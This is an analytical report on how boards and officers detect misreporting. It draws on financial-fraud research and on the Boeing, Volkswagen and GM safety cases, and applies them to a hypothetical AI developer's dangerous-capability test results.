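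Accounting rules also limit what a chief executive can ask for, but they still leave room to distort earnings. In a survey of nearly 400 finance chiefs and other finance executives, respondents estimated that 20% of companies intentionally distort their earnings in any given period while still following the rules, typically by about 10% of earnings, the Star Tribune reported. A head of safety works with far looser standards, since the developer largely designs its own tests and sets its own thresholds. At the hypothetical company whose model broke into the practice network in 12 of 40 attempts, a chief executive who wanted to launch would only need to ask whether the four disputed runs had been fair, and would not have to request a false number. The right answer is so uncertain that a head of safety who gives way may have honestly changed his or her mind.

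A finance chief can also resist a false figure by telling the chief executive that the auditor will never accept it. This defense can fail because some auditors do substandard work, but an auditor examines every listed company's accounts each year. A head of safety cannot use this defense for a test that no outside evaluator has been assigned to check.

The comparison with financial misreporting is weakest on delay. Listed companies must publish their accounts by a deadline, so officers with bad results have to report them or falsify them. An AI developer can usually postpone a launch. After a result of 30%, the hypothetical company could add safeguards, test again and release the model six weeks late without misleading anyone. If the model would have earned $50 million a week, the delay would cost $300 million, and a rival might get to market first. A chief executive who can't accept that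 may press for shorter tests or quicker sign-off instead of a particular score. The report could then be incomplete even if every figure in it is accurate.

Optimistic reporting also causes trouble for the two officers in different ways. Counting profit early always leaves the next year's accounts short. A model wrongly reported as safe may run for years without an accident, and then no one has to cover up the claim. The problem arises when the company tests its next model. Suppose the hypothetical company unfairly threw out the four runs, reported 22%, and now has a stronger model that succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts, or 35%. If the company reports that honestly, it may prompt someone to recheck the old result, which was really 30% and over the 25% threshold. To get the new model under the threshold, the testers would have to throw out six successful attempts instead of four.

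## Insider-dominated boards and fraud

A finance chief or head of safety pressured by the chief executive can appeal to the board. The appeal is worth little if most of the directors are insiders who also work for the chief executive, and stock exchanges have responded by requiring more independent directors. In the 1990s, researchers found more inside directors at companies accused of fraud than at similar companies. For frauds that began after 2000, the difference was smaller and may have been due to chance. It is harder to establish whether insiders on the board make fraud more likely than whether the two tend to occur together.

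### How researchers compare boards

In the Journal of Accountancy, the COSO researchers reported that the boards of companies the SEC accused of fraud from 1987 to 1997 consisted mostly of insiders and gray directors. A quarter of the companies had no audit committee, and most of the others had committees that met about once a year. But these were small companies, and honest companies of that size may have had similar boards.

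Researchers therefore pair each fraud company with a similar one that has not been accused of fraud. In a 1996 article in *The Accounting Review*, Mark Beasley, later one of the COSO researchers, matched 75 fraud companies with 75 others of similar size from the same industry, stock exchange and period. If the fraud companies still have more insiders, size and industry are unlikely to be the reason.

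Many researchers then use a logistic regression to separate one feature of a board from others that tend to accompany it. If p is the probability that a company commits fraud, its odds of fraud are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The regression assumes that

ln(odds) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the company, such as the percentage of inside directors, or 1 if the chief executive chairs the board and 0 if not. Each b is a coefficient that the researchers estimate from the sample. Increasing x₁ by one unit while the other features stay the same multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁, so the odds fall if b₁ is negative.

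Agrawal and Chadha (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, studied 159 American companies that restated (corrected) their published earnings in 2000 or 2001. They paired each with a company of similar size in the same industry that had not restated. Of the restating companies, 18% had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance, compared with 44% of the others. After adjusting for size and profitability, Agrawal and Chadha report that the probability of restating was 0.30 lower for a company with such a director.

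That figure corresponds to a coefficient of about −1.39. If the two companies in a pair are alike in every respect, each has a 50% chance of being the one that restated, or odds of 1. If they differ only in that one has the financial expert, that company's chance falls to 20%, or odds of 0.25. Its odds are therefore 75% lower, and the coefficient is ln(0.25).

The drop of 30 percentage points applies only within these pairs, each of which matches a company that restated with one that did not. Suppose that 4% of all companies without a financial expert restate in a given year. Their odds of restating are 4/96, or about 0.042. For companies with an expert, the odds would be a quarter of that, or about 0.010, which is a probability of about 1%. The same coefficient would therefore mean a drop of about three percentage points among ordinary companies.

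### Early findings on insiders, chairs and audit committees

Beasley found that the companies without fraud had a significantly higher percentage of outside directors. Their outside directors also owned more of the company and had served longer. In *Causes and Consequences of Earnings Manipulation* (1996), Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney studied companies that had faced SEC enforcement actions. They linked manipulated earnings to boards dominated by management and to chief executives who also chaired the board.

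*Board Composition and Corporate Fraud* (Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma, 2004) examined frauds from 1978 to 2001 and found less fraud at companies with more independent directors. The researchers compared 133 accused companies with 133 matched ones and argued that their results supported new stock exchange rules requiring a majority of independent directors, according to Accounting Today's *Study: Independent Directors Discourage Fraud*.

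Other researchers found no such link. In Agrawal and Chadha's sample, independent directors held 69% of the seats at restating companies and 68% at the others. Schnake, Fredenberger and Williams, in *The Influence of Board Characteristics on the Frequency of 10-K Investigations*, studied 180 financial companies from 1998 to 2002 and found that the share of outside directors had no significant effect on how many investigations and lawsuits a company faced.

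These studies differ in what they measured. A restatement can correct an honest mistake, and regulators prompted only 25 of the 159 that Agrawal and Chadha studied. Many lawsuits against financial companies do not involve false accounts. Independent directors could therefore deter deliberate fraud, as Beasley's and Uzun's results suggest, without making much difference to errors or lawsuits.

The evidence against letting the chief executive chair the board is weaker. A doctoral dissertation, *Empirical investigation of the relevance and predictive ability of the SAS 99 fraud risk factors*, lists combining the two roles as a warning sign, along with large shareholdings by insiders and few outsiders on the audit committee. Its statistical model correctly identified 72% of fraud companies. If it also correctly classified 72% of honest companies, and one company in ten were committing fraud,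 it would flag about 32 of every 100 companies, of which only about seven would be fraudulent.

Having one person serve as both chief executive and board chair is also too common to distinguish many fraud companies from others. In Agrawal and Chadha's study, the chief executive chaired the board at 64% of restating companies and 62% of the others. In COSO's study of frauds from 1998 to 2007, Beasley and colleagues found the same person in both jobs at 70% of fraud companies and 68% of matched ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

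Findings on audit committees conflict as well. Reviewing earlier research in 2000, Beasley and colleagues cited Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney among those who had linked fraud to weak audit committees. But Agrawal and Chadha report that Beasley's own 1996 study found no difference in who sat on these committees between firms with and without fraud.

Agrawal and Chadha also found no link between restatements and the independence of the audit committee, but their sample could hardly have revealed one. Independent directors made up an average of 94% of the committee both at companies that had restated and at those that had not. Contrary to the case for independence, the finance chief sat on the audit committee at 10% of the companies that had not restated and only 2% of those that had, but this difference was no longer significant once they accounted for other features of the committee.

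### The smaller gap after 2000

In COSO's later study, Beasley and colleagues obtained shareholder documents from the first year of the fraud for 203 of the 347 companies they studied, and matched each of the 203 with a similar company. Insiders held 30% of board seats at the fraud companies and 25% at the matched companies. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.010). But the gap was small in practice, with an average of 2.3 insiders on a board of 7.7 at the fraud companies and 2.0 on a board of 8.0 at the matched companies.

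The main American exchanges changed their governance rules in 2000, so the researchers also compared 113 frauds that began in 1991–1999 with 52 that began in 2001–2004.

| | Fraud, 1991–1999 | No fraud, 1991–1999 | Fraud, 2001–2004 | No fraud, 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside directors, share of board | 32% | 28% | 25% | 23% |
| Outside directors with no disclosed ties, share of board | 56% | 59% | 67% | 66% |
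| Audit committee has at least three members | 61% | 74% | 92% | 92% |
| Audit committee has no insiders | 80% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Audit committee has an accounting or finance expert | 33% | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| Chief executive chairs the board | 70% | 70% | 66% | 58% |

In the 1990s, fraud companies had significantly more inside directors (p = 0.069, under the study's threshold of 0.10). The three differences in the table on audit committees were also significant. For the later frauds, none of the differences in the table was significant, and the researchers concluded that board make-up may no longer be associated with fraud.

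The later sample is too small to show that the link disappeared. For the 113 earlier pairs, a 4-point gap with a p-value of 0.069 implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If boards varied as much in the later period, the standard error for its 52 pairs would be about 3.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gap would run from about −4 to 8 points. The true gap could therefore have vanished or doubled. Even if it had stayed at 4 points, 52 pairs would have produced a significant result only about a third of the time. Beasley and colleagues also caution that their smaller samples could miss real differences.

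The comparison also leaves out the 38 frauds that began in 2000, more than in any other year. The gap was 5 points across all 203 pairs but only 4 and 2 points in the two periods, so it must have been much larger in 2000:

(203 × 5 − 113 × 4 − 52 × 2) ÷ 38 ≈ 12 points.

Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 7 to 17 points. Adding the frauds from 2000 to the later period raises its gap from 2 points to about 6, which is larger than the gap in the 1990s. If they are added to the earlier period instead, the gap falls from 6 points in that period to 2 in the later one. Whether the gap shrank therefore depends heavily on where the frauds from 2000 are counted. Beasley and colleagues added them to the later period and describe the results as very similar to their main ones, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

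### What the exchange rules could have changed

If the gap did shrink, the new rules may have made boards too similar for researchers to see an effect. This explanation fits audit committees well. The exchanges adopted a recommendation that these committees have at least three members, and by 2001–2004, 92% of both fraud companies and honest companies met it. If every company had a committee that size, and this prevented a fifth of all frauds, comparing the two groups would still show no benefit.

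This explanation is weaker for the board as a whole. Agrawal and Chadha note that the New York Stock Exchange proposed requiring a majority of independent directors only in August 2002, and Accounting Today was still describing the rule as new in 2004. Many of the frauds in the later group must have begun before the rule applied. Boards were becoming more independent anyway, but insiders still held about a quarter of the seats, so companies could still differ in how independent their boards were.

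Companies may also have followed the rules without making their boards any more willing to challenge the chief executive. At the fraud companies, audit committees met an average of 2.6 times a year in the 1990s and 5.1 times in 2001–2004. The increase was similar at the matched companies, from 2.9 to 4.9. Meeting more often doesn't necessarily mean that committee members asked difficult questions.

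Chief executives also had considerable influence over appointments. At about 80% of companies in each group of Agrawal and Chadha's sample, the chief executive sat on the board's nominating committee or the board had none. A director chosen this way can meet every test of independence and still feel indebted to the chief executive. If honest companies chose their directors in much the same way, counting independent directors would do little to distinguish them from fraudulent ones.

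Another possibility is that board independence once helped but later stopped helping, perhaps because executives learned to manage outside directors. The COSO figures don't show whether this or one of the other explanations is correct.

### Whether insiders cause fraud

The early link between insider-dominated boards and fraud may never have been causal. The clearest difference between the boards in COSO's study was that those at fraud companies met more often, 7.7 times a year compared with 6.6 at the others (p = 0.001). The extra meetings are unlikely to have caused the fraud. Beasley and colleagues suggest that many of the fraud companies were in financial trouble, which led their boards to meet more often.

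A domineering founder might both fill the board with employees and insist on false accounts, which could explain why companies that commit fraud have more insiders on their boards. If so, replacing two of the employees with outsiders might change nothing. Matching companies by size and industry does not rule this out, because two software companies of the same size can have very different founders.

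Some results were also the opposite of what one would expect if closeness to management were the problem. Only 6% of fraud companies had a non-employee director who was related to an officer, compared with 13% of the matched companies. The researchers tested about 80 features of boards, committees and dealings with insiders, so chance alone would make about eight look significant at their threshold. They found 18 in the full sample, so some of the differences are probably real and others are probably due to chance. The difference in inside directors had one of the lower p-values, which makes it less likely to be due to chance but doesn't show that it is causal.

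A more convincing test would track fraud before and after a rule change in two groups of companies, those that had to replace insiders and those that already complied. If fraud fell further among the companies that had to change, their own choice of directors could not easily explain the difference. COSO's before-and-after comparison does not separate the two groups.

Khanna and colleagues came closer to a test of this kind when they used deaths among executives and directors to check the link they had found between fraud and the chief executive's appointees. Independent directors can owe their seats to the chief executive just as insiders can, so the study's result supports giving someone else control over appointments more directly than it supports limiting the number of insiders.

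The COSO figures seem to contradict even this. About 80% of directors at fraud companies had joined after the chief executive took office, compared with 77% at the matched companies, and the difference was not significant. The findings may differ because COSO's researchers could count only frauds that came to light, whereas Khanna and colleagues also estimated hidden ones.

The same problem affects the comparisons of insiders and outsiders. If insider-dominated boards made fraud both more common and harder to detect, the two effects could cancel out, and a matched study would find no difference.

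Some of the 203 supposedly honest matched companies will also have been committing undetected fraud, about 14 of them at the rates Dyck and colleagues estimate for large companies. This would make the two groups look slightly more alike than they were.

The evidence is therefore consistent with fewer insiders reducing the risk of fraud modestly or not at all. It gives little support to the idea that replacing one or two insiders would, by itself, greatly reduce that risk.

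### Directors who understand the accounts

Agrawal and Chadha's largest effect concerned expertise. Independent directors with a background in accounting or finance were also less common on the audit committees of restating companies, 15% of which had one, compared with 33% of the other companies. COSO's researchers, however, found that such experts were more common on the audit committees of fraud companies in the 1990s, and found no difference in 2001–2004.

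The findings may conflict partly because the studies defined experts differently. Agrawal and Chadha counted only independent experts, while the COSO study counted any director with the right experience. This difference matters less for audit committees, which had few insiders in either study. Companies heading for trouble may also have recruited accountants to help, which would make experts look harmful in the COSO data.

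Alternatively, financial experts may be better at catching mistakes than at stopping deliberate fraud. An expert who reads the accounts carefully may notice that a company booked a sale too early, but may not notice that a sale never happened if the chief executive and the finance chief have both vouched for it and someone has forged the contract. This would explain why experts were rarer at companies that restated, but no rarer at companies that the SEC accused of fraud. However, the restatements did not all correct innocent mistakes, and the link with expertise held when Agrawal and Chadha left out some of the less serious ones, such as those that raised earnings.

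Well-run companies might also be more likely to appoint experts and less likely to make errors. Agrawal and Chadha found that companies with experts had not been more profitable. This makes that explanation somewhat less likely, but a profitable company can still have careless accountants.

At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be an independent director who understands how safety tests work. At the hypothetical company that reported "22%, below threshold", such a director might ask how many runs the testers had excluded, and whether they had checked the failed attacks for the same fault. Those questions could well expose an honest mistake by the testers. But if the chief executive knew about the four missing runs and wanted to hide them, the director would probably need to see the logs.

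## Why formally independent boards can still miss misreporting

American stock exchanges judge a director's independence mostly by financial and family ties. A 2007 draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas) summarizes the 2003 rules. A director is not independent if the director or a close relative worked for the company in the previous three years or has a connection to its auditor, or if the director works for a business that deals with the company. An engineer who left the company four years ago can therefore count as independent.

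Directors who meet the formal tests of independence may still be too friendly with the chief executive to ask hard questions, or may owe the chief executive their seats. They may also know too little about the subject to see what is wrong with a report, or hear only what management tells them. Researchers have studied the first two problems mostly by looking at chief executives' pay and dismissals, so their findings are only indirect evidence about misreporting.

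### Friends of the chief executive

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, counted social ties between directors and the chief executive as well as financial and family ones. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards they studied were independent. Only 62% were independent once social ties counted, so about 29% of the boards that met the usual definition (25 of every 87) failed the stricter one. Boards that met both definitions paid their chief executives less and made pay and dismissal depend more on the company's performance.

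Investors seem to notice network ties between chief executives and independent directors. *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) describes research in which share prices reacted badly to merger bids by companies with many such ties. Those companies also had a lower market value relative to their assets. Both effects were strongest where shareholders had weak rights.

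There is much less evidence that friendship leads to misreporting. Khanna and colleagues found no significant link between social ties and fraud. A director may be willing to overpay a friend but not to ignore false accounts, which could get the director sued. Social ties are worth knowing about, but on present evidence they are a weaker warning sign than how a director was appointed.

### Directors who joined under the chief executive

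Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Their measure is simple:

co-option = co-opted directors ÷ all directors

At American companies in the S&P 1500, a share index of large, medium and small companies, an average of 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted between 1996 and 2010. About half of the independent directors were co-opted.

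Poor share returns were less likely to lead to a chief executive's dismissal when more of the board was co-opted, meaning appointed after the chief executive took office. The average board had ten directors, about five of them co-opted. With eight co-opted directors, roughly one standard deviation more, the link between poor returns and dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker. If a bad year adds three percentage points to the chance of dismissal under the average board, it would add only about one point under a board with eight co-opted directors. The overall share of independent directors had no significant effect on this link. The link was stronger on boards with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive, and weaker on boards with more co-opted independent directors.

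Companies rarely admit to dismissing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced. Some of those executives will have left for better jobs. The dismissal results are also based on the minority of companies that had at least one such departure.

Success might both protect a chief executive from dismissal and give them more say over appointments, in which case co-option would not be the cause of the job security. To test this, Coles and colleagues used the stock exchange rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies without an independent majority had to add independent directors, and because the chief executive was already in office, every newcomer counted as co-opted. If a board of ten had four independent directors and everyone on it predated the chief executive, replacing two insiders with independent directors would raise the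 independent share from 40% to 60% and the co-opted share from zero to 20%. The main results broadly held up in this test. A reform meant to make boards more independent may therefore have given some chief executives more directors who joined during their tenure.

Some research favours co-opted directors. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, and suggests that chief executives take more worthwhile risks when they worry less about their jobs. A secure chief executive might also be readier to admit a bad test result, but has less to lose if caught hiding one. Khanna and colleagues link fraud to directors who arrived under the chief executive, which suggests that the second effect is larger, at least for accounting fraud.

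Co-option is a poor measure at companies whose founder is still in charge, because nearly every director will have joined under the founder. It will be high whether the founder picked the directors personally or had no say. At these companies it is better to ask who proposed each director and who could have rejected the choice.

### Knowing what to ask

Agrawal and Chadha found that companies with an independent financial expert on the board were much less likely to have to correct their accounts, but the COSO researchers found no such difference for fraud.

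Expertise helps because a misleading report can contain all the facts needed to see through it. Suppose the hypothetical AI company reports its 8 successes in 36 attempts to the board, with a footnote that testers excluded four successful runs because of a misconfigured network. Most directors would probably read on, but one who understood testing would ask whether the same fault had affected any of the 28 failures. The testers excluded a third of the 12 successes. If the fault had also affected a third of the failures, excluding those too would leave 8 successes in about 27 attempts. That is a rate of 30%, the same as before any exclusions and above the company's threshold of 25%. There may be a good answer, for instance that the fault made the network easier to enter and so turned up mainly in successful attacks, but the board won't hear it unless a director asks.

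Boards may have to accept directors with some ties to AI developers to get expertise in testing advanced AI. Many people with that expertise have probably worked for a developer, invested in one or evaluated models for one. The exchange rules would not treat an expert as independent if their employer sells testing to the company, but they would allow a former member of the company's own test team to qualify three years after leaving. The former tester might know what to ask, but might also be friends with the people being questioned.

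Even a very good expert can recognize only the problems that reach the board. If half of all serious problems reach the directors in some form, and the directors recognize one in five of those, they notice 10% of the total. An expert who recognizes four in five would raise that to 40%, but would still miss the half that never reaches them.

### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models how a chief executive decides what to tell a board that both advises and monitors. The chief executive knows things about the company that the directors do not. Sharing this information helps the directors give better advice, but it also helps them monitor more closely and makes them more likely to interfere. An independent board monitors more strictly than a friendly one, so the chief executive has more to lose by being open with it. If the board is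 strict enough, the chief executive withholds the information, and the shareholders might have done better with a friendlier board.

In a simplified version, let A be the value of good advice to the chief executive and L the loss if the board overrules him or her. Let p₁ be the chance that the board does so when it has the information, and p₀ the chance when it does not. The chief executive shares the information if

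A > (p₁ − p₀) × L

Suppose the chief executive of the hypothetical AI company knows about the four excluded runs and wants to launch on time. Advice from experienced directors, perhaps on how to release the model to a few customers first, is worth $1 million to the executive. A delay would cost the executive $4 million in lost bonus and share value. The table compares two boards, using invented probabilities.

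| | Friendly board | Strict board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the board delays the launch without knowing about the runs | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that it delays the launch if it knows | 20% | 60% |
| Expected cost to the chief executive of telling the board | $0.6 million | $2 million |
| Value of the board's advice | $1 million | $1 million |
| The chief executive's choice | Tell | Keep quiet |
| Resulting chance of a delay | 20% | 10% |

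When informed, the strict board is three times as likely as the friendly one to act, but it delays the launch half as often overall because it is rarely informed. If delay is the right decision, the company is safer with the friendly board.

This result assumes that the board can learn about the runs only from the chief executive. Suppose instead that the strict board has some chance, q, of finding out another way, perhaps from an internal auditor with access to the logs. If the chief executive keeps quiet, the chance of a delay is 10% plus q × 50%. Once q passes 20%, the strict board delays the launch more often than the friendly one, even though the chief executive still tells it nothing. Once q passes 50%, the chief executive gains too little from keeping quiet to justify losing the board's advice, so he or she tells the board everything, and the chance of a delay rises to 60%.

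A penalty for hiding the information greatly reduces the chance of discovery needed to make disclosure worthwhile. If the board dismisses a chief executive it catches, costing him or her another $4 million, a one-in-six chance is enough. At those odds, silence reduces the expected cost of a delay by about $1.67 million, but it also costs the chief executive the $1 million of advice and an expected $0.67 million from dismissal, so the gain equals the loss. The threat of dismissal has to be believable, however, and Coles and colleagues' results suggest that a heavily co-opted board would find it hard to make a believable threat.

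The case for a friendly board also weakens when the chief executive does not want advice. If the advice in the example were worth nothing, telling even the friendly board would cost $0.6 million and bring no benefit. A chief executive who has already decided to deceive people is in roughly that position, and is unlikely to confess even to a friendly board. The model therefore explains deliberate fraud less well than it explains why chief executives keep quiet about awkward problems they would like help with.

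The evidence supports parts of the model. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied companies where most of the independent directors sat on at least two of the three main board committees, and so spent much of their time on monitoring. These companies manipulated their earnings less, but their boards gave worse strategic advice. The weaker advice would fit with chief executives telling these boards less, though the directors may simply have been too busy to advise well. The lower earnings manipulation suggests that, at least for financial reporting, the benefits of closer monitoring outweighed the harm from any loss of openness.

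Companies with more independent directors tend to be more transparent. This seems to contradict the model, but it is unclear which causes which, as Armstrong, Core and Guay (2013) point out in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* A company that is open with investors may tell its board no more than it tells investors.

In *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, Kim and Lu (2016) found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their own top executives. This did not happen at companies that added independent directors with social ties to the chief executive. A stricter board may therefore get its briefings from executives who are more loyal to the chief executive than before.

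### Where outside directors can find things out

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used new rules that forced some companies to add outside directors to test how such directors affect performance. It found that adding them improved performance where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened it where learning was hard.

The study measured how hard it was for outsiders to understand a company by the number of financial analysts following it, the error in their profit forecasts and how much those forecasts differed. A company is easy for an outsider to understand if many analysts follow it and their forecasts are all accurate. In the 2007 draft, 36% of companies in 2000 did not yet meet the coming requirement for a fully independent audit committee, and not meeting it raised the share of outsiders on the board by about 11 percentage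 points by 2005.

One extra outsider on a board of ten raised the annual return on assets by 2.9 percentage points at companies where outsiders could easily get information, and cut it by 3.9 points where information was hard to get. Across all companies, the effects roughly cancelled out, which may be why so many earlier researchers found that outside directors made little difference. The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size, because the draft's estimates are suspiciously large. One implies that switching from insider to outsider control at an easily understood company would raise its share returns over five years by 387 percentage points.

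Uninformed outside directors may hurt profits by turning down good projects, but they would probably just fail to notice misreporting. Analysts' forecasts measure how well outsiders understand a company's finances, and a company with predictable profits could still have unknown dangers. For safety, a better measure might be how many outside evaluators can test the company's models and how closely their results agree. At the hypothetical company, where only the testers hold the logs, new outside directors would find it very hard to get information and might achieve little until that became easier.

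In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that internal audit could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He cites research linking internal audit to better fraud prevention in other industries. He also warns that senior managers can capture the audit unit, and that its value depends on its members' ability to recognize bad practice. An auditor whose budget and career depend on the chief executive would add little to q in the example above.

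### The case for keeping some insiders

A chief executive who is the only insider on a board may be the only person at its meetings who knows whether a briefing is complete. Outside directors can ask whether testers excluded any runs, but unlike an inside director who runs the safety tests, they can't tell whether the answer is true.

In economists' models, as Duchin and colleagues explain in their draft, the best mix of directors balances insiders' better information against their greater temptation to serve themselves. Under these models, a company should have more insiders on its board when outsiders find it hard to learn about the company. Companies seem to behave this way, although the difference is small. The share of independent directors was about 3 percentage points lower at companies that were hard for outsiders to learn about than at those that were easy to learn about.

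A head of safety who sits on the board can be useful even though he or she works for the chief executive and may stay silent, as many finance chiefs have. In the example with the dismissal penalty, the chief executive starts to share the information once the chance of discovery passes one in six. An insider who would speak up one time in four would therefore be enough, and might never have to do it. Insiders are more likely to speak up if the chief executive can't dismiss them without the board's approval, or if they could easily find another job.

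This is a reason to have one or two well-informed insiders on the board besides the chief executive, but not to let insiders control it. The fraud companies that COSO studied had only slightly more inside directors than similar companies, which gives little reason to worry about adding one. A board concerned about its independence could instead have the head of safety attend every meeting without a vote. The directors would get most of the same information if they sometimes met the head of safety without the chief executive.

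### Questions for any board

An investor, a regulator or someone considering a seat on a board could ask its members:

- Who proposed each independent director, who could have refused, and how many of them joined after the current chief executive took office?
- Which directors are friends of the chief executive, or have studied, worked or invested with him or her, however long ago?
- Which director could explain how the company ran its most important safety test, and what would have changed the result?
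- When did the board last receive bad news that had not come through the chief executive or someone the chief executive can dismiss?
- Can a director get the original test records without management's permission, and has any director done so in the past year?
- Which employees below the chief executive brief the board, and do directors ever question them alone?
- What happened the last time the board found out that an officer had kept something from it?

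## Who misreported safety in aviation, cars and medical testing

Chief executives seem less likely to be convicted over a false safety report than over false accounts. In the scandals over Boeing's 737 MAX, Volkswagen's emissions software and General Motors' ignition switch, prosecutors mostly charged engineers and managers, or nobody. The founder of the blood-testing company Theranos went to prison, but the jury convicted her only of deceiving investors. These famous cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't provide a rate to compare with the SEC's 89%.

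### Boeing's flight-control software

Airlines began flying the 737 MAX in 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots, but marketed the MAX as an update that needed little new training. It told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, that MCAS would act only in a rare high-speed maneuver. Boeing later extended the software to low speeds. The FAA officials who set pilot training did not learn of the change and left MCAS out of their report. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

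In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived Federal Aviation Administration officials about a change to the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The department accepted that senior management had not facilitated the deception. It charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot. He had written to a colleague in 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in 2022.

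The case against Boeing lasted longer. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), the Justice Department brought a charge of defrauding the government in 2021, but made an agreement that would spare Boeing a trial in return for a payment and better compliance with the laws against fraud. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025 the department returned with a new deal that required no guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the charge in November. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety, but that he had no power to block it. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*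 (2026), refused in May to rehear the case.

Boeing has no conviction over the MAX. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms of the final deal: $444.5 million for the victims' families, a $243.6 million fine, and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programs. Boeing therefore spends about 40% of the total on itself. The deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Some families had wanted a public trial of executives, according to Fortune (2025).

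No senior officer of Boeing faced a criminal charge. The SEC accused Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive at the time of the crashes, of misleading investors afterwards about the aircraft's safety. He paid $1 million in 2022 without admitting or denying the accusation. Almost all of Boeing's directors were independent under the stock exchange's rule, though Muilenburg chaired the board until October 2019. The directors may have heard little about the danger. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue over allegations that the board had no safety committee and did not regularly discuss aircraft safety.

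### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The company gave the false results to regulators and advertised the cars as clean. It admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015.

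A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in May 2025, after a trial of almost four years. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, received two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). RetailWire's *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Slammed With Prison Time Over $30 Billion Diesel Emissions Scandal* reports suspended sentences of a year and ten months for an emissions specialist and a year and three months for Heinz-Jakob Neusser. Neusser, the head of development, was the most senior of the four but received the lightest sentence. He took that job only in 2013, years after engineers had devised the software used to cheat emissions tests.

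American courts had already sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017, after both pleaded guilty. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan and dealt with regulators there, received seven years. The company also pleaded guilty that year.

Prosecutors in both countries also charged Martin Winterkorn, the group's chief executive until the scandal broke, who denies wrongdoing. His German trial opened in September 2024, but the court halted it within weeks because of his health. Rupert Stadler, the chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, admitted guilt. In 2023 a Munich court gave him a suspended sentence and a fine because, after the scandal had become public, he let dealers go on selling cars that others had rigged.

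German law separates a company's managers from its supervisory board, so no top executive sat on the board that oversaw Winterkorn, but the board was still not independent. Workers' representatives held half of its 20 seats, the Porsche and Piëch families held more than half of the shareholders' votes, and Ferdinand Piëch, a former chief executive, chaired it until April 2015. Volkswagen has maintained that the directors learned of the cheating only when American regulators announced it. Piëch reportedly told prosecutors that he had warned several of them earlier that year, which they denied. In 2021, lawyers working for the supervisory board concluded that, from July 2015, Winterkorn had failed to find out promptly what the software did.

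### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) misreported safety mostly by staying silent about a defect. The ignition switch in several of its small car models could slip out of position during driving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM's engineers had identified the defect by 2005, but the company did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. At that time GM linked the switch to 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

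In 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to tell the safety regulator about a defect in some of its cars and had misled customers about the cars' safety. It paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and a court dismissed the charges against the company in 2018.

Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, gave the fullest account of who knew about the faulty ignition switch. He described one committee after another that reviewed the problem and failed to act. He found that top executives, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, did not know about it until December 2013, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM forced out 15 employees. More than half were senior legal and engineering executives, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report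 released*. Valukas also described GM lawyers who failed to heed warnings that the company might have to pay punitive damages.

Valukas was not independent of GM, because he chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for the company (Insurance Journal, 2014). The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, wrote to him that his report had left out documents showing that GM's highest management regarded stalling as a safety defect. Even if that is true, the executives could have known that stalling was dangerous without knowing that this switch caused it. The criticism weakens Valukas's conclusion about the top executives but does not disprove it.

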